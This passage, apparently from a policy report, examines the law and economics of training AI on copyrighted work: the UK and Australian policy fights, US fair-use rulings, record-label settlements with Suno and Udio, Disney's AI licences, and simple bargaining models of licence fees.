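| Exception with opt-out | Permission only if the owner has reserved the work | 3% |

Ninety-five per cent of responses favored one of the two options without a new copyright exception. About 300 supported the government's option, and another 1.5 per cent expressed no preference.

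The consultation percentages don't measure public opinion, because a songwriter had a good reason to fill in the form, whereas someone who might benefit slightly from a better chatbot had almost none. They also omit the roughly 1,400 responses that arrived by email. But ministers did learn from them how much organized opposition to expect.

Much of that opposition was already famous. *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (Stan, 2026) describes two protests organized by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive: a silent album backed by more than 1,000 musicians, and a book without any text, signed by 10,000 writers. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led the fight in Parliament, which ended in a compromise recorded in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Berry and Huang, lawyers at Linklaters, explain, the Act required the government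 to report on the use of protected works in AI development and assess the economic impact of each option. Ministers could no longer claim that an exception would be good for growth without publishing their evidence.

UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026) records the technology department's announcement on 18 March 2026 that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The department acknowledged that the vast majority of the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" the opt-out.

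The campaigners had blocked a law they disliked, but the government didn't adopt the option they wanted, which 88 per cent had chosen. Under the version it assessed, even models trained abroad would have had to comply with British copyright law before companies could offer them in Britain. Officials feared that some companies would delay their products or leave the British market.

The statement was still enthusiastic about AI. In it, the department called AI "the technological revolution of our times" and said it wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It also promised £500 million for a unit to build British AI businesses and £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers. The government had accepted the idea that AI is national progress but declined to change copyright law for it, perhaps partly because it could support AI companies in other ways without angering artists such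 as Paul McCartney.

The retreat left most questions open. DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) points out that neither the report nor the assessment changes the law or addresses whether training is legal. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for mandatory disclosure of training data. The government replied on 27 August that it wouldn't change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and would support both sectors. It was still considering a transparency duty.

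In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the issue and when the government would open the consultation on digital replicas it had promised for the summer. No new copyright bill seems to have followed by early December.

For now, a developer generally needs permission to train on copyrighted work in Britain, but may not need it if the training takes place elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

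### Australia rules out an exception, then reconsiders

While Britain was still deciding, a Lords committee asked ministers whether they would follow Australia's example, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In October 2025 the Australian attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which means copying works so that computers can analyse them. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economics, had raised the idea, and creative and media industries had fiercely opposed it. The Australian government repeated its position the following April in its reply to a Senate inquiry, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

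The companies then made a more concrete offer. Australasian Lawyer describes a Treasury briefing note, released under freedom of information laws, for a meeting between the treasurer and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic was proposing to invest US$15 billion in Australian AI infrastructure, but the investment was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". It had not asked for an outright exemption. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that AI companies also pitched a fund for creative workers and that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing.

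David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that the cabinet was considering a larger bargain that would exchange a copyright exemption for at least $50 billion of data centre investment and about $350 million a year for a creative fund. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The government said his claim was inaccurate. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the idea of an exemption split the governing Labor party.

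Artists had also lobbied the Australian government. A delegation led by APRA AMCOS met the arts minister, and the campaign published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to side with them. He said in a speech that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition quotes him as adding that control included the price of the work, and that "anything less, is theft".

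But the speech didn't settle the law. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) notes that Albanese announced new rules for data centres and an Office of AI but left copyright reform unresolved. Two months later Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government proposal called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options:

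- A company that had signed deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian work whose owner hadn't digitally protected it.
- Collecting societies and similar organizations could license all the work in their industry, including work by people who weren't members.

Both options had an opt-out. Under the first, an illustrator might fare worst, because a developer that paid large publishers and labels could then use her pictures without paying her. Under the second, a society could pay her if it could identify her work. Both options are hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would control the price. Michaelia Cash, the opposition Coalition's spokesperson on legal affairs, called the proposal a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on".

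That week OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia unless talks could get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment that depends on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment", and offered to negotiate a price.

Foreign organizations joined the protest in October and November. News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories argued that the reported proposals would clearly violate several treaties, including the Berne Convention on copyright and Australia's trade agreement with the United States. The Digital Creators Coalition added that a fund reserved for Australians would break that agreement's rule that each country treat the other's citizens like its own.

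The objection to an Australians-only fund is specific and could affect how the government designs one. The wider claim of a "clear violation" is less certain. European countries have an opt-out, and Japan and Singapore have looser rules, yet all of them belong to the Berne Convention. Singapore also has a trade agreement with the United States. Those rules may breach the treaties too, but their existence makes that claim hard to defend without a ruling.

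Australia's Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). In its final report in November, the committee concluded that creators should be paid when their work trains AI models, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It recommended making payment easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) describes the result as support from both main parties for a new way to compensate artists, while the music industry still opposed any change.

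In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. The recommendations aren't law, and the government hasn't decided what to do with them. As of early December 2026, Australia still has no training exception, but the government no longer firmly rules out every version of one.

### What American courts have decided

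The United States has no rule specifically for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to qualify.

Three rulings from 2025 show how much fair use depends on the facts of each case. In February a judge rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from Thomson Reuters' legal research service to build a competing one. Ross's product wasn't generative AI. In June Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books it had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In Meta's case, Chhabria ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm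 to their market. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. A future plaintiff might bring evidence like the study of AI novels by Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues.

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle the authors' claims about pirated copies. The company paid because of how it had obtained the books, so the settlement doesn't prove that developers must pay to train, though people sometimes treat it as proof. A settlement also sets no precedent, and Alsup's ruling on training had gone in Anthropic's favor. If the company had bought and scanned second-hand copies, it might have paid a few dollars for each, and the authors would have received nothing from the sale.

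The settlement therefore doesn't establish a market price for training on a book, though the $3,000 figure may influence what authors ask for. It also left other companies' cases undecided. Australasian Lawyer reports that an estimated 81 AI copyright lawsuits were before American courts in February 2026. So the Australian Treasury told its minister that Anthropic's reliance on fair use was legally unsettled.

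US federal policy on AI training is mixed. In July 2025 President Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. According to an Indian technology association quoted by the Digital Creators Coalition, the Copyright Office found a developing market for training licences and recommended letting it mature before intervening. The Coalition also reports that the American government opposed an Indian proposal to let developers train without permission in return for payments set by law. That opposition could appeal both to developers, who would avoid compulsory fees, and to rights holders, who would avoid compulsory licences.

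### Who paid for the research

Biga's brief supports the growth argument by estimating that an opt-out would preserve €942 billion in potential additional European GDP by 2035, compared with a rule requiring permission. It estimates that an unrestricted exception would deliver €1.2 trillion. Biga attributes the €258 billion difference to letting owners reserve their work.

A footnote in the Lisbon Council's brief discloses that Meta financed the six-month project. Meta trains its own models and was one of the companies that authors sued, so it would benefit directly from a copyright exception. The Lisbon Council deserves credit for the disclosure, and the brief does not recommend the unrestricted exception that would help Meta most. It defends Europe's existing law and argues against compulsory licensing, the alternative that would cost AI companies the most.

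Meta's funding is a reason to check the assumptions, but it doesn't make them wrong. Both totals compare a looser rule with one that would "substantially slow down" AI development. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how much licensing would slow development, which developers and rights holders disagree about. If collecting societies made licensing cheap by handling most of it, the benefit would shrink. The totals also don't show who would receive the money. Biga acknowledges that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners and that no rule can maximise both.

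The brief also recommends letting AI products become mature and profitable before charging their developers for training data. Meta is already one of the most profitable companies in the world, so this advice might suit a start-up better.

Rights holders also pay for research. ARIA, the Australian recording industry's trade body, commissioned a poll from RedBridge Group and announced it in *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*. Laguilles (2026) reports in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* that 78 per cent of 1,524 adults supported keeping the requirement for permission and 9 per cent wanted to change it. Support was at least 65 per cent in every age, gender, income and education group. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a margin that large, but the question described companies using creative work without permission, while the government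 was considering schemes that would include payment. People might answer differently if pollsters asked about an opt-out with compensation.

A survey by Britain's Independent Society of Musicians, which also signed the October letter to Albanese, has a more serious problem, because most respondents had no way to check their answers. The government's assessment cites the survey's finding that 99 per cent of creators said developers had scraped their work without consent, but developers seldom disclose exactly what they trained on. In the artists' survey from the same assessment, 63 per cent didn't know whether their work had been scraped. The musicians may well be right, given how much music is online, but the figure is better evidence of what they believe than of what happened to their recordings.

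The letter's signatories complain that the Australian proposals would reduce rights holders' control over their "investments". A record company might describe a song as an investment, but the songwriter probably wouldn't. Some signatories, such as the Authors Guild and the Association of Illustrators, represent creators, but none of this research measures how much of any licence fee would reach those creators.

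Developers spend far more on AI than any collecting society could spend on a campaign. The society may still have an advantage with voters, because it can bring a well-known singer to Parliament who can explain why she wants to be paid without relying on an economic model.

### What moved each government

In Britain, both sides say the campaign was effective. Newton-Rex told the Guardian that it made the government see that the public wanted AI companies to pay. Antony Walker of the trade group techUK said rights holders had been very effective at "shouting down the debate". Both have a motive for saying so, since a campaigner would like credit for a win and a lobbyist would rather blame a loss on noise than on better arguments. But the government's own statement supports them.

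Kidron's seat in the Lords probably mattered more than fame, since Elton John could get the plan into the newspapers but couldn't require an impact assessment. Dinenage, in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), also emphasizes how many lesser-known creators had raised concerns. Once officials had to examine the growth argument, they couldn't put a value on the claimed growth. Ministers would have found it harder to retreat if the assessment had shown that an exception was worth £20 billion a year.

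Promised investment explains why Australia reopened the question better than arguments about growth and culture do. The government had heard those arguments before October 2025 and rejected an exception anyway. By July 2026 Anthropic was offering a specific sum, and by September officials were consulting on an opt-out. Anthropic probably hadn't simply won the argument, because the Treasury note shows that officials who doubted its legal claims still took its investment seriously. The sequence doesn't prove that the money caused the change, and the government might say it was looking for a way to pay artists whom the existing law doesn't help.

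The threat to withhold investment was also weaker than it sounded. In September, although copyright law had not changed, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, leasing part of a proposed $32 billion site. Information Age reports that Anthropic expects to use the site to run its models, not to train them. OpenAI had already made a deal for an Australian data centre the previous year. A copyright exception might bring training to Australia as well, but data centres bring many of the construction jobs and the demand for electricity whether they train models or run them.

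Existing law helps to explain why the companies bargained with ministers in Australia but argued their case in court in the United States. An American developer can train a model on copyrighted work without a licence and claim fair use if it is sued. Australia has no equally flexible defence, so a developer that wants to train there without individual licences needs Parliament to change the law. The same company can therefore emphasise investment when it lobbies in Canberra and compare training to a student's reading when it defends itself in a San Francisco court.

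The Australian government also first promised certainty to artists, then extended the promise to the AI companies it had been protecting them from. In October 2025 Rowland ruled out an exception so that creators would have "certainty". Anthropic then asked for certainty about its liability, and the leaked proposal listed certainty for AI companies among its principles. The government can't have borrowed the word from Anthropic's request, because Rowland had used it earlier.

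"Theft" has a clearer history. The Senate committee that dismissed the companies' cultural argument used the word about AI training in 2024, well before Prime Minister Albanese did. It is at least as loaded as "progress", since a court may find that some training doesn't infringe copyright. If he adopted anyone's language, it was that of the companies' critics. His officials were consulting on an opt-out two months later.

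## Who owns the models, the catalogues and the deals between them

While ministers debated what AI developers could use without permission, Disney and some of the largest record companies were selling developers licences. The contracts are private and the companies seldom disclose prices, but their announcements and lawsuits show a good deal about who can charge whom.

### Four markets

Woodbridge and O'Hare divide the supply chain for AI-made work into five layers, from the underlying models up to the user's intentions. Separating four markets (computing power, models, creative tools, and catalogues of existing works) is more useful for finding out who collects the money.

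Computing power looks more concentrated when measured by chip sales than by computer rental. In the mid-2020s, analysts commonly credited Nvidia with 80 per cent or more of AI chip sales. Most AI companies rent their computers, however, and Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had about 30 per cent of that market in 2025, Microsoft 20 and Google 13.

Reliable market shares don't seem to exist for models that make music, pictures or video. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Suno passed two million paid subscribers in February, but calculating its share would require the same figure for its rivals. Figures for creative tools tend to measure something other than market share. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a 2025 Adobe survey in which 86 per cent of creators used generative AI, but that includes people who use only Adobe's competitors. Adobe is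 also hard to classify, because it sells Photoshop, trains its own Firefly models and runs a library of stock pictures.

Recorded music has better figures. Economists usually summarize them with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's market share in per cent. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of thousands of tiny companies. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 40 per cent adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10 per cent each add only 400 in total.

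Universal has about 30 per cent of the world's recorded-music revenue, Sony 22 and Warner 16. Thousands of independent labels and artists share the other 32 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of market shares. The three largest companies contribute 1,640 points (900, 484 and 256), and the independents would add only 32 even if each had a full 1 per cent. The total of about 1,670 is what six companies of equal size would produce. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

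Recorded music is therefore just under the threshold, but many independent labels release their records through distributors that the big three own. If those distributors gave each of the big three control of another four per cent of the market, the index would be 34² + 26² + 20², or 2,232. The same calculation for cloud computing gives roughly 1,470 before adding the smaller firms. By this measure, recorded music is slightly more concentrated than cloud computing, though in the market for chips, Nvidia's share alone would contribute at least 6,400 points.

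The index also leaves out how easily a buyer can replace one seller with another. Someone who wants to remix a Taylor Swift song can't use a Warner recording instead, but a developer training a general song generator mostly needs a lot of varied music, and one large catalogue may do nearly as well as another. Universal should therefore have more power over a company that sells remixes of its stars' songs than over one that sells newly generated songs.

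### Universal, Warner and the song generators

The three major record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, announcing a "compensatory legal settlement", licences for both its recordings and its songwriters' compositions, and a joint service to launch in 2026 (Universal Music Group, 2025). Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026* reports that Universal's artists can choose whether to take part, and that those who do will earn money from both the training and the AI music based on their work. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reports that they should also receive some of the settlement money. None of these accounts gives a payment rate.

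Udio's customers immediately lost the ability to export their songs, though the company kept its existing model running. A subscriber who had made an album there could play it on Udio but not release it elsewhere. After complaints, Udio gave customers 48 hours to download their earlier work. In July 2026 it added copy protection to its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). In the announcement, the head of the copy protection supplier praised Udio for making music creation "more accessible and interactive".

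The agreement appears to be in force, but the promised service was still in development in September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). It does not seem to have launched by early December.

Universal's settlement did not include Sony or Warner, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Dominoes start to drop* (2025) noted at the time. Warner made its own deal with Udio three weeks later, also covering both recordings and compositions. Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for ‘next-generation’ AI music platform* reports that Warner had announced a partnership with Stability AI an hour earlier.

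Warner's settlement with Suno, later that month, has had more visible results. Warner said its artists would have full control over whether new AI songs used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list leaves out the recordings used for training, which usually belong to the label. Suno has since signed BMG and Believe and released its v6 models, so this deal stands. Suno's customers can still download songs, up to a monthly limit.

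Musicians who used Suno's older models lost them in September. Suno's settlement with Warner required the company to retire those models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Rehak argues that users who lease a model depend on whoever runs it, but in this case the company running the model had to accept a catalogue owner's terms.

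Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, says it is wrong to think of these partnerships as a way to acquire training data. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) quotes him saying that v6 learned from licensed music and from users' preferences. Suno makes two versions of every song a customer requests and records which one the customer likes. Brody may be sincere, but his description also suits Suno's legal defence. A busy market in training licences would help the labels show that Suno's earlier models had deprived them of income, which would weaken the company's claim of fair use.

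Universal and Sony have no licence with Suno and are still suing it. Brody says v6 contains no data from either company, but both companies argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno has admitted that it used a downloading program to get audio from YouTube for its earlier models.

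The labels' new complaint, filed on 18 September, lists 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. If every recording qualified, Suno would owe between $45 million and $9 billion. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion this year. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the new case until it rules on fair use in the first, which covers about 560 recordings (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

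In September, Universal gained another partner in ElevenLabs, a company best known for artificial voices. The two announced that they would build a service for remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences", using only music from artists who agree (Universal Music Group, 2026). *«Еще недавно это звучало бы безумно»*, a piece in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the service as still being built in mid-November (Лубнина, 2026). Both companies promise fair pay but don't say how much. ElevenLabs will keep its existing song generator separate from the new service. A singer who refuses to take part can keep her songs out of the remixes, but she can't stop the song generator from competing with them.

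Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, sees such licences partly as a way to turn AI companies from defendants into paying customers. The order of events supports this view, since Udio spent over a year in court with Universal and Warner before it signed anything, and Suno did the same with Warner.

### The musicians who can't opt out

A musician hired to play on a recording usually doesn't own any of it and is not a "participating artist" who can say yes or no to its use. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner on behalf of such players, claiming that the companies licensed recordings to two AI firms without paying the musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*.

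The AFM, a musicians' union, bases its case against UMG and Warner on its labor agreement rather than on copyright. The agreement requires a record company to notify the union and negotiate payment when it puts a recording to a "new use", and the union argues that training a model is one. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, reports that the companies say the matter belongs in contract negotiations, not in court, because the agreement has no pay scale for AI. They asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he was still considering the request in September. If he refuses, the labels might have to disclose the terms of their AI deals, which would give the public more information about this market than their press releases have.

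The union also accuses the labels of hypocrisy. In 2024 the labels told a court that song generators harmed human creators, and now they say these particular creators have no claim to the proceeds. Universal has said its artists will share in the Udio money, so Houghton's claim that the labels keep everything goes further than the evidence. Featured singers may well be paid while session players get nothing.

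The labels' public language changed along with their interests. In 2024 they described AI companies as mass infringers. By 2026 Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, was promising that responsible AI would "unlock new revenue opportunities". The settlements are a simpler explanation for this change than the possibility that years of optimistic talk about AI persuaded him. The money seems to have come before the enthusiasm here, while the argument about techno-positivism predicts the opposite order.

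Some musicians have a right over the use of their names and likenesses that their label can't easily sell for them. In September the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others sued Suno for exploiting their names and likenesses. The Chicks and other musicians joined them in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, a page that collects news reports. The complaint makes no copyright claim. If it succeeds, a singer might be able to refuse or charge for an imitation of her voice even if somebody else owns all her recordings.

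### Disney's two partners

In December 2025 Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years so that users of the video app Sora could put them into short clips. The agreement looked important for about three months. DoNews' *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026) describes Disney as the first big film company to license its characters to an AI video tool.

The deal was unusual because Disney, the licensor, was also to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The animators who had designed the characters could not refuse the licence, because Disney owned their work. Actors were better protected, because the licence excluded their faces and voices. Fans could share the clips they made, and Disney planned to show a selection on its streaming service, but fans would not have owned any rights to characters such as Elsa or Iron Man.

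OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the deal ended. DoNews reports that Disney's investment had not been completed, though the article's subheading says Disney's billion went down the drain. OpenAI's official reason for the closure was a shift towards robotics and simulating the world. People inside the company said that Sora was using too many chips and getting in the way of more profitable products. If they were right, computing power decided the outcome, and owning some of the most valuable characters in the world didn't let Disney make OpenAI use scarce chips on them.

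Disney soon found alternatives. In August it agreed to let people on TikTok make short videos from its films and series. In *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*, Lang (2026) presents this deal as the successor to the failed one. In November Disney announced that Adobe would help build AI models tailored to Disney's own properties. Adobe (2026) described this as deepening an existing relationship. In *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, Manfredi (2026) quotes the promise that the models will be "human-centered and artist-led".

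The Adobe deal is still in place, and it differs from the others because Disney is both the catalogue's owner and the customer. Disney presumably pays Adobe, and no licence fee has to go to the people who drew the pictures. Lang (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, contrasts Disney's spending on automation with its layoffs. Concept art does not fit easily with the idea that people will supply the concepts and leave the execution to AI, because concept artists work out what a character or place should look like by drawing it.

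### How much a licence pays

Some simple bargaining theory explains why both sides care so much about the legal default. Suppose a licence is worth V = 100 to a developer. Without a deal the developer could still make 20, perhaps by training on old music that is out of copyright, and the creator could make 10 by licensing the work elsewhere. A deal therefore creates a gain of 100 − 20 − 10 = 70. If they split the gain equally, the creator gets the 10 she could have had anyway plus half of 70, or 45. In general, the payment is

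p = ½ (V + creator's outside option − developer's outside option).

If the government introduces a training exception with an opt-out, works whose owners have not opted out may be nearly as good as the creator's, so the developer's outside option rises to 80. The gain from a deal shrinks to 10, and the creator gets 10 + 5 = 15. Her work is as useful to the developer as before, and she still has the right to refuse, but her fee has fallen by two thirds. If the developer's outside option rose above 90, there would be no gain to split and no deal.

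In the United States, the developer's outside option is to risk a lawsuit. A developer might expect an even chance of winning on fair use, which would leave it with 80, or losing, which would leave it 40 in debt after damages. The average is 20, so the licence fee is again 45. A clear victory for developers on fair use would lower the fee to 15, and a clear defeat would raise it. This helps explain why cautious companies on both sides might prefer to settle before a judge rules.

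The formula assumes that each side knows what the other could do without a deal, which is often untrue. The journalist Alex Reisner, who built a tool for searching training collections, told NPR that many artists are still surprised to find their work there. He blames the persuasive stories that technology companies tell about a "magical resource". Secrecy probably explains more of the surprise, since even an artist who distrusted those stories would have had no list to check.

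Unequal parties also rarely split the gain evenly. An illustrator who needs the money this month may accept a quarter of it, which in the first example would give her 27.50. A record company with a legal department and thousands of other songs to sell can wait for a better offer.

### Paying for training and paying artists

Most rights holders' organizations conclude that developers should need a licence to train on creators' work, because training for free enriches developers at creators' expense. Kupferschmid (2026) makes this case on behalf of the Copyright Alliance in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, as lawsuits against AI companies pass one hundred. The Music Artists Coalition, which campaigns for performers, goes a little further and asks for the artist's own consent, fair pay, and openness about how companies use the music.

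Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow doubt that stronger copyright would help most artists. Their book *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022) describes creative industries as an hourglass, with many creators at one end, a large audience at the other, and a few companies controlling the narrow part in between. A musician who wants to reach listeners has to accept those companies' terms. If Parliament gives her a valuable new right, the companies can require her to sign it over with her other rights, which makes them stronger. Doctorow has applied this argument to AI, warning that standard contracts would soon require artists to sign over any right to control training. He adds that high licence fees would limit AI development to developers rich enough to pay them.

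The bargaining example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a record label owns the creator's rights and passes on a fifth of what it receives to the creator.

| Rule | Developer keeps | Label keeps | Artist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Exception with an opt-out | 85 | 12 | 3 |

The opt-out gives the developer 30 more, which is what rights holders complain about. Of that 30, 24 comes from the label and 6 from the artist. Restoring the requirement for permission would triple the artist's income from training, though the label would gain four times as much as she would. Someone who cares only about the artist should prefer that rule, unless the label uses its larger income to impose worse terms in her next contract, which Giblin and Doctorow think is roughly what happens.

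There is a precedent for the label keeping most of the money. The major record companies received shares in Spotify when they licensed their music to it. Warner sold its shares in 2018 for $504 million and credited a quarter of that, $126 million, to artists. Artists who still owed their label an advance got a smaller debt instead of a cheque. Houghton mentions that AI settlements have also included shares.

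Other deals have protected creators better. Universal promises singers a choice about joining its services with Udio and ElevenLabs, a choice they would not have under a contract that took all their rights. Anthropic's settlement with authors split the money for most trade books evenly between author and publisher by default. Stars and their managers have the leverage to insist on such terms, and the court had to approve the book settlement. The session players had neither that leverage nor a court's review, but they may still win because of an old union contract.

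Beyond free training, Giblin and Doctorow favor collective bargaining, time limits on contracts, and a right for artists to see the accounts. These measures could accompany either legal default. If the artist's share in the example were fixed at half, she would get 22.50 under a permission rule and 7.50 under the opt-out, both more than the corresponding figures in the table. The law on training and the artist's contract are separate decisions, though public arguments often treat the first as settling the second.

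Their worry about small developers depends on how owners set their prices. Suppose the licence is worth only 30 to a small developer, which could make 5 without it. An even split would give a price of ½ (30 + 10 − 5) = 17.50, which it could afford. But if the label offers everyone the same contract at 45, only the large developer signs. Charging a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, since a start-up with few customers owes very little. GEMA, the German collecting society that beat Suno in a Munich court in July, proposed such a licence in 2024, at 30 per cent of a developer's net income. By contrast, a small company could not survive many lawsuits like the one from the music publisher Round Hill, which wants damages from Suno that could reach $1 billion and says it won't settle.

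### Is this "techno-feudalism"?

The economist Yanis Varoufakis claims in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism has already ended, and he thinks arguments about prices and contracts miss this larger change. In his account, capitalist firms made profits by selling things in markets, while the owners of digital platforms collect rent from everyone who has to use their property, as Apple does when it takes a cut of app store sales. Users also add to the property's value by working on it unpaid. He compares the platforms to fiefs and their users to serfs.

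One can test this by asking what a fief in AI music would look like. The owner would earn mainly by charging for access, the people working there couldn't leave with what they made, and nobody else would have much power over the owner.

Udio fits the second condition closely, since its users can't take their songs elsewhere. Suno's customers also supply unpaid labor of a kind when they choose between two versions of a song, which helps train the next model. Both companies charge for access. But the third condition is far from met. Suno competes with Udio and ElevenLabs, a record company made it retire its own products, and it is defending itself in several countries. Customers can cancel a subscription quickly, although they may lose their songs.

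Part of the rent also goes to an older kind of owner, the record companies. Warner can charge Suno because a legislature gave it exclusive rights over recordings, and such rights existed long before data centres. Udio stopped exports as part of its agreement with Universal. Payments from AI companies to record companies are hard to explain with a theory that gives the platform all the power.

Evgeny Morozov raised a broader objection to theories of this kind in New Left Review in 2022. He argued that technology companies invest enormous sums and compete hard with each other, as capitalists do and feudal lords did not. The end of Sora supports his argument, because OpenAI seems to have moved its chips to more profitable uses, whereas feudal lords didn't close their manors and leave their serfs to find new ones when another crop was more profitable.

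Varoufakis is right that dependence on a platform can matter more than the price of a subscription. But "rent", "lock-in" and "concentration" describe that dependence more precisely than his term "technofeudalism", and each gives researchers something to measure.

### Models anyone can download

Models that people can download and run themselves do the most to counter this dependence. If many people can offer a model, nobody can charge much more than the cost of running it. The best of these "open-weight" models was only about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, according to the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compared their benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given score had been falling about 13-fold a year.

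Both estimates are based on tests of general models on tasks such as answering science questions and writing code. They may not hold for pictures, video and music, for which no equivalent estimates seem to exist.

Images are the most encouraging case. In October 2025 Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 reached first place in a popular public ranking of image generators, even though anyone could download it. But running it took at least three of the expensive chips that data centres use, so an illustrator could own a copy and still have to rent a computer from one of a few large companies.

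Companies that release open models can easily stop doing so. Alibaba let people download its Wan 2.2 video model in July 2025, but two months later it kept the next version, Wan 2.5, on its own servers. Anyone who wants to use the newer model depends on Alibaba for access.

Open models for music have been weaker. Stable Audio Open, released in 2024, was trained on recordings under free licences and produced clips of up to 47 seconds. ACE-Step, released in 2025, could generate a whole song with vocals. Neither became a serious commercial rival to Suno.

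Warner's licensing deal required Suno to retire its old models. Suno also limits downloads and has committed to marking its output so that others can identify it. A developer that has published its model can't promise any of this, because anyone with a copy can remove the restrictions. Since such a developer couldn't agree to these terms, requiring permission for training could favor closed models even if every label charged reasonable fees.

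Falling computing costs won't solve this either. Suppose a developer spends 90 on computing and 10 on a catalogue. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the developer spends 9 on computing and still 10 on the catalogue, which is now more than half of the total. Cheaper computing lets more companies enter the market, but they all need music, and the same three record companies own most of it.

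## What platforms do with AI-made work

After a program produces a song or picture, a company other than the program's maker usually decides who hears or sees it. Musicians reach listeners through services such as Spotify and Deezer, and many painters find buyers on Instagram. These platforms can hide, label, delete or stop paying for millions of works by changing one rule.

### How a song gets heard and paid for

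Spotify has about 100 million songs, according to MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*, so listeners depend heavily on its recommendations. Ranking software estimates how likely each person is to enjoy a song, largely from what they and similar listeners have played, and puts the most likely songs first. Editors also compile playlists by hand. Listeners can still search for a song that isn't recommended, but hardly anyone searches for one they have never heard of, so losing recommendations hurts a new artist much more than a famous one.

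*Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Spotify identifies low-effort tracks partly by how often listeners skip or flag them. This is a sensible way to find spam, but people also skip difficult music that took a lot of work to write.

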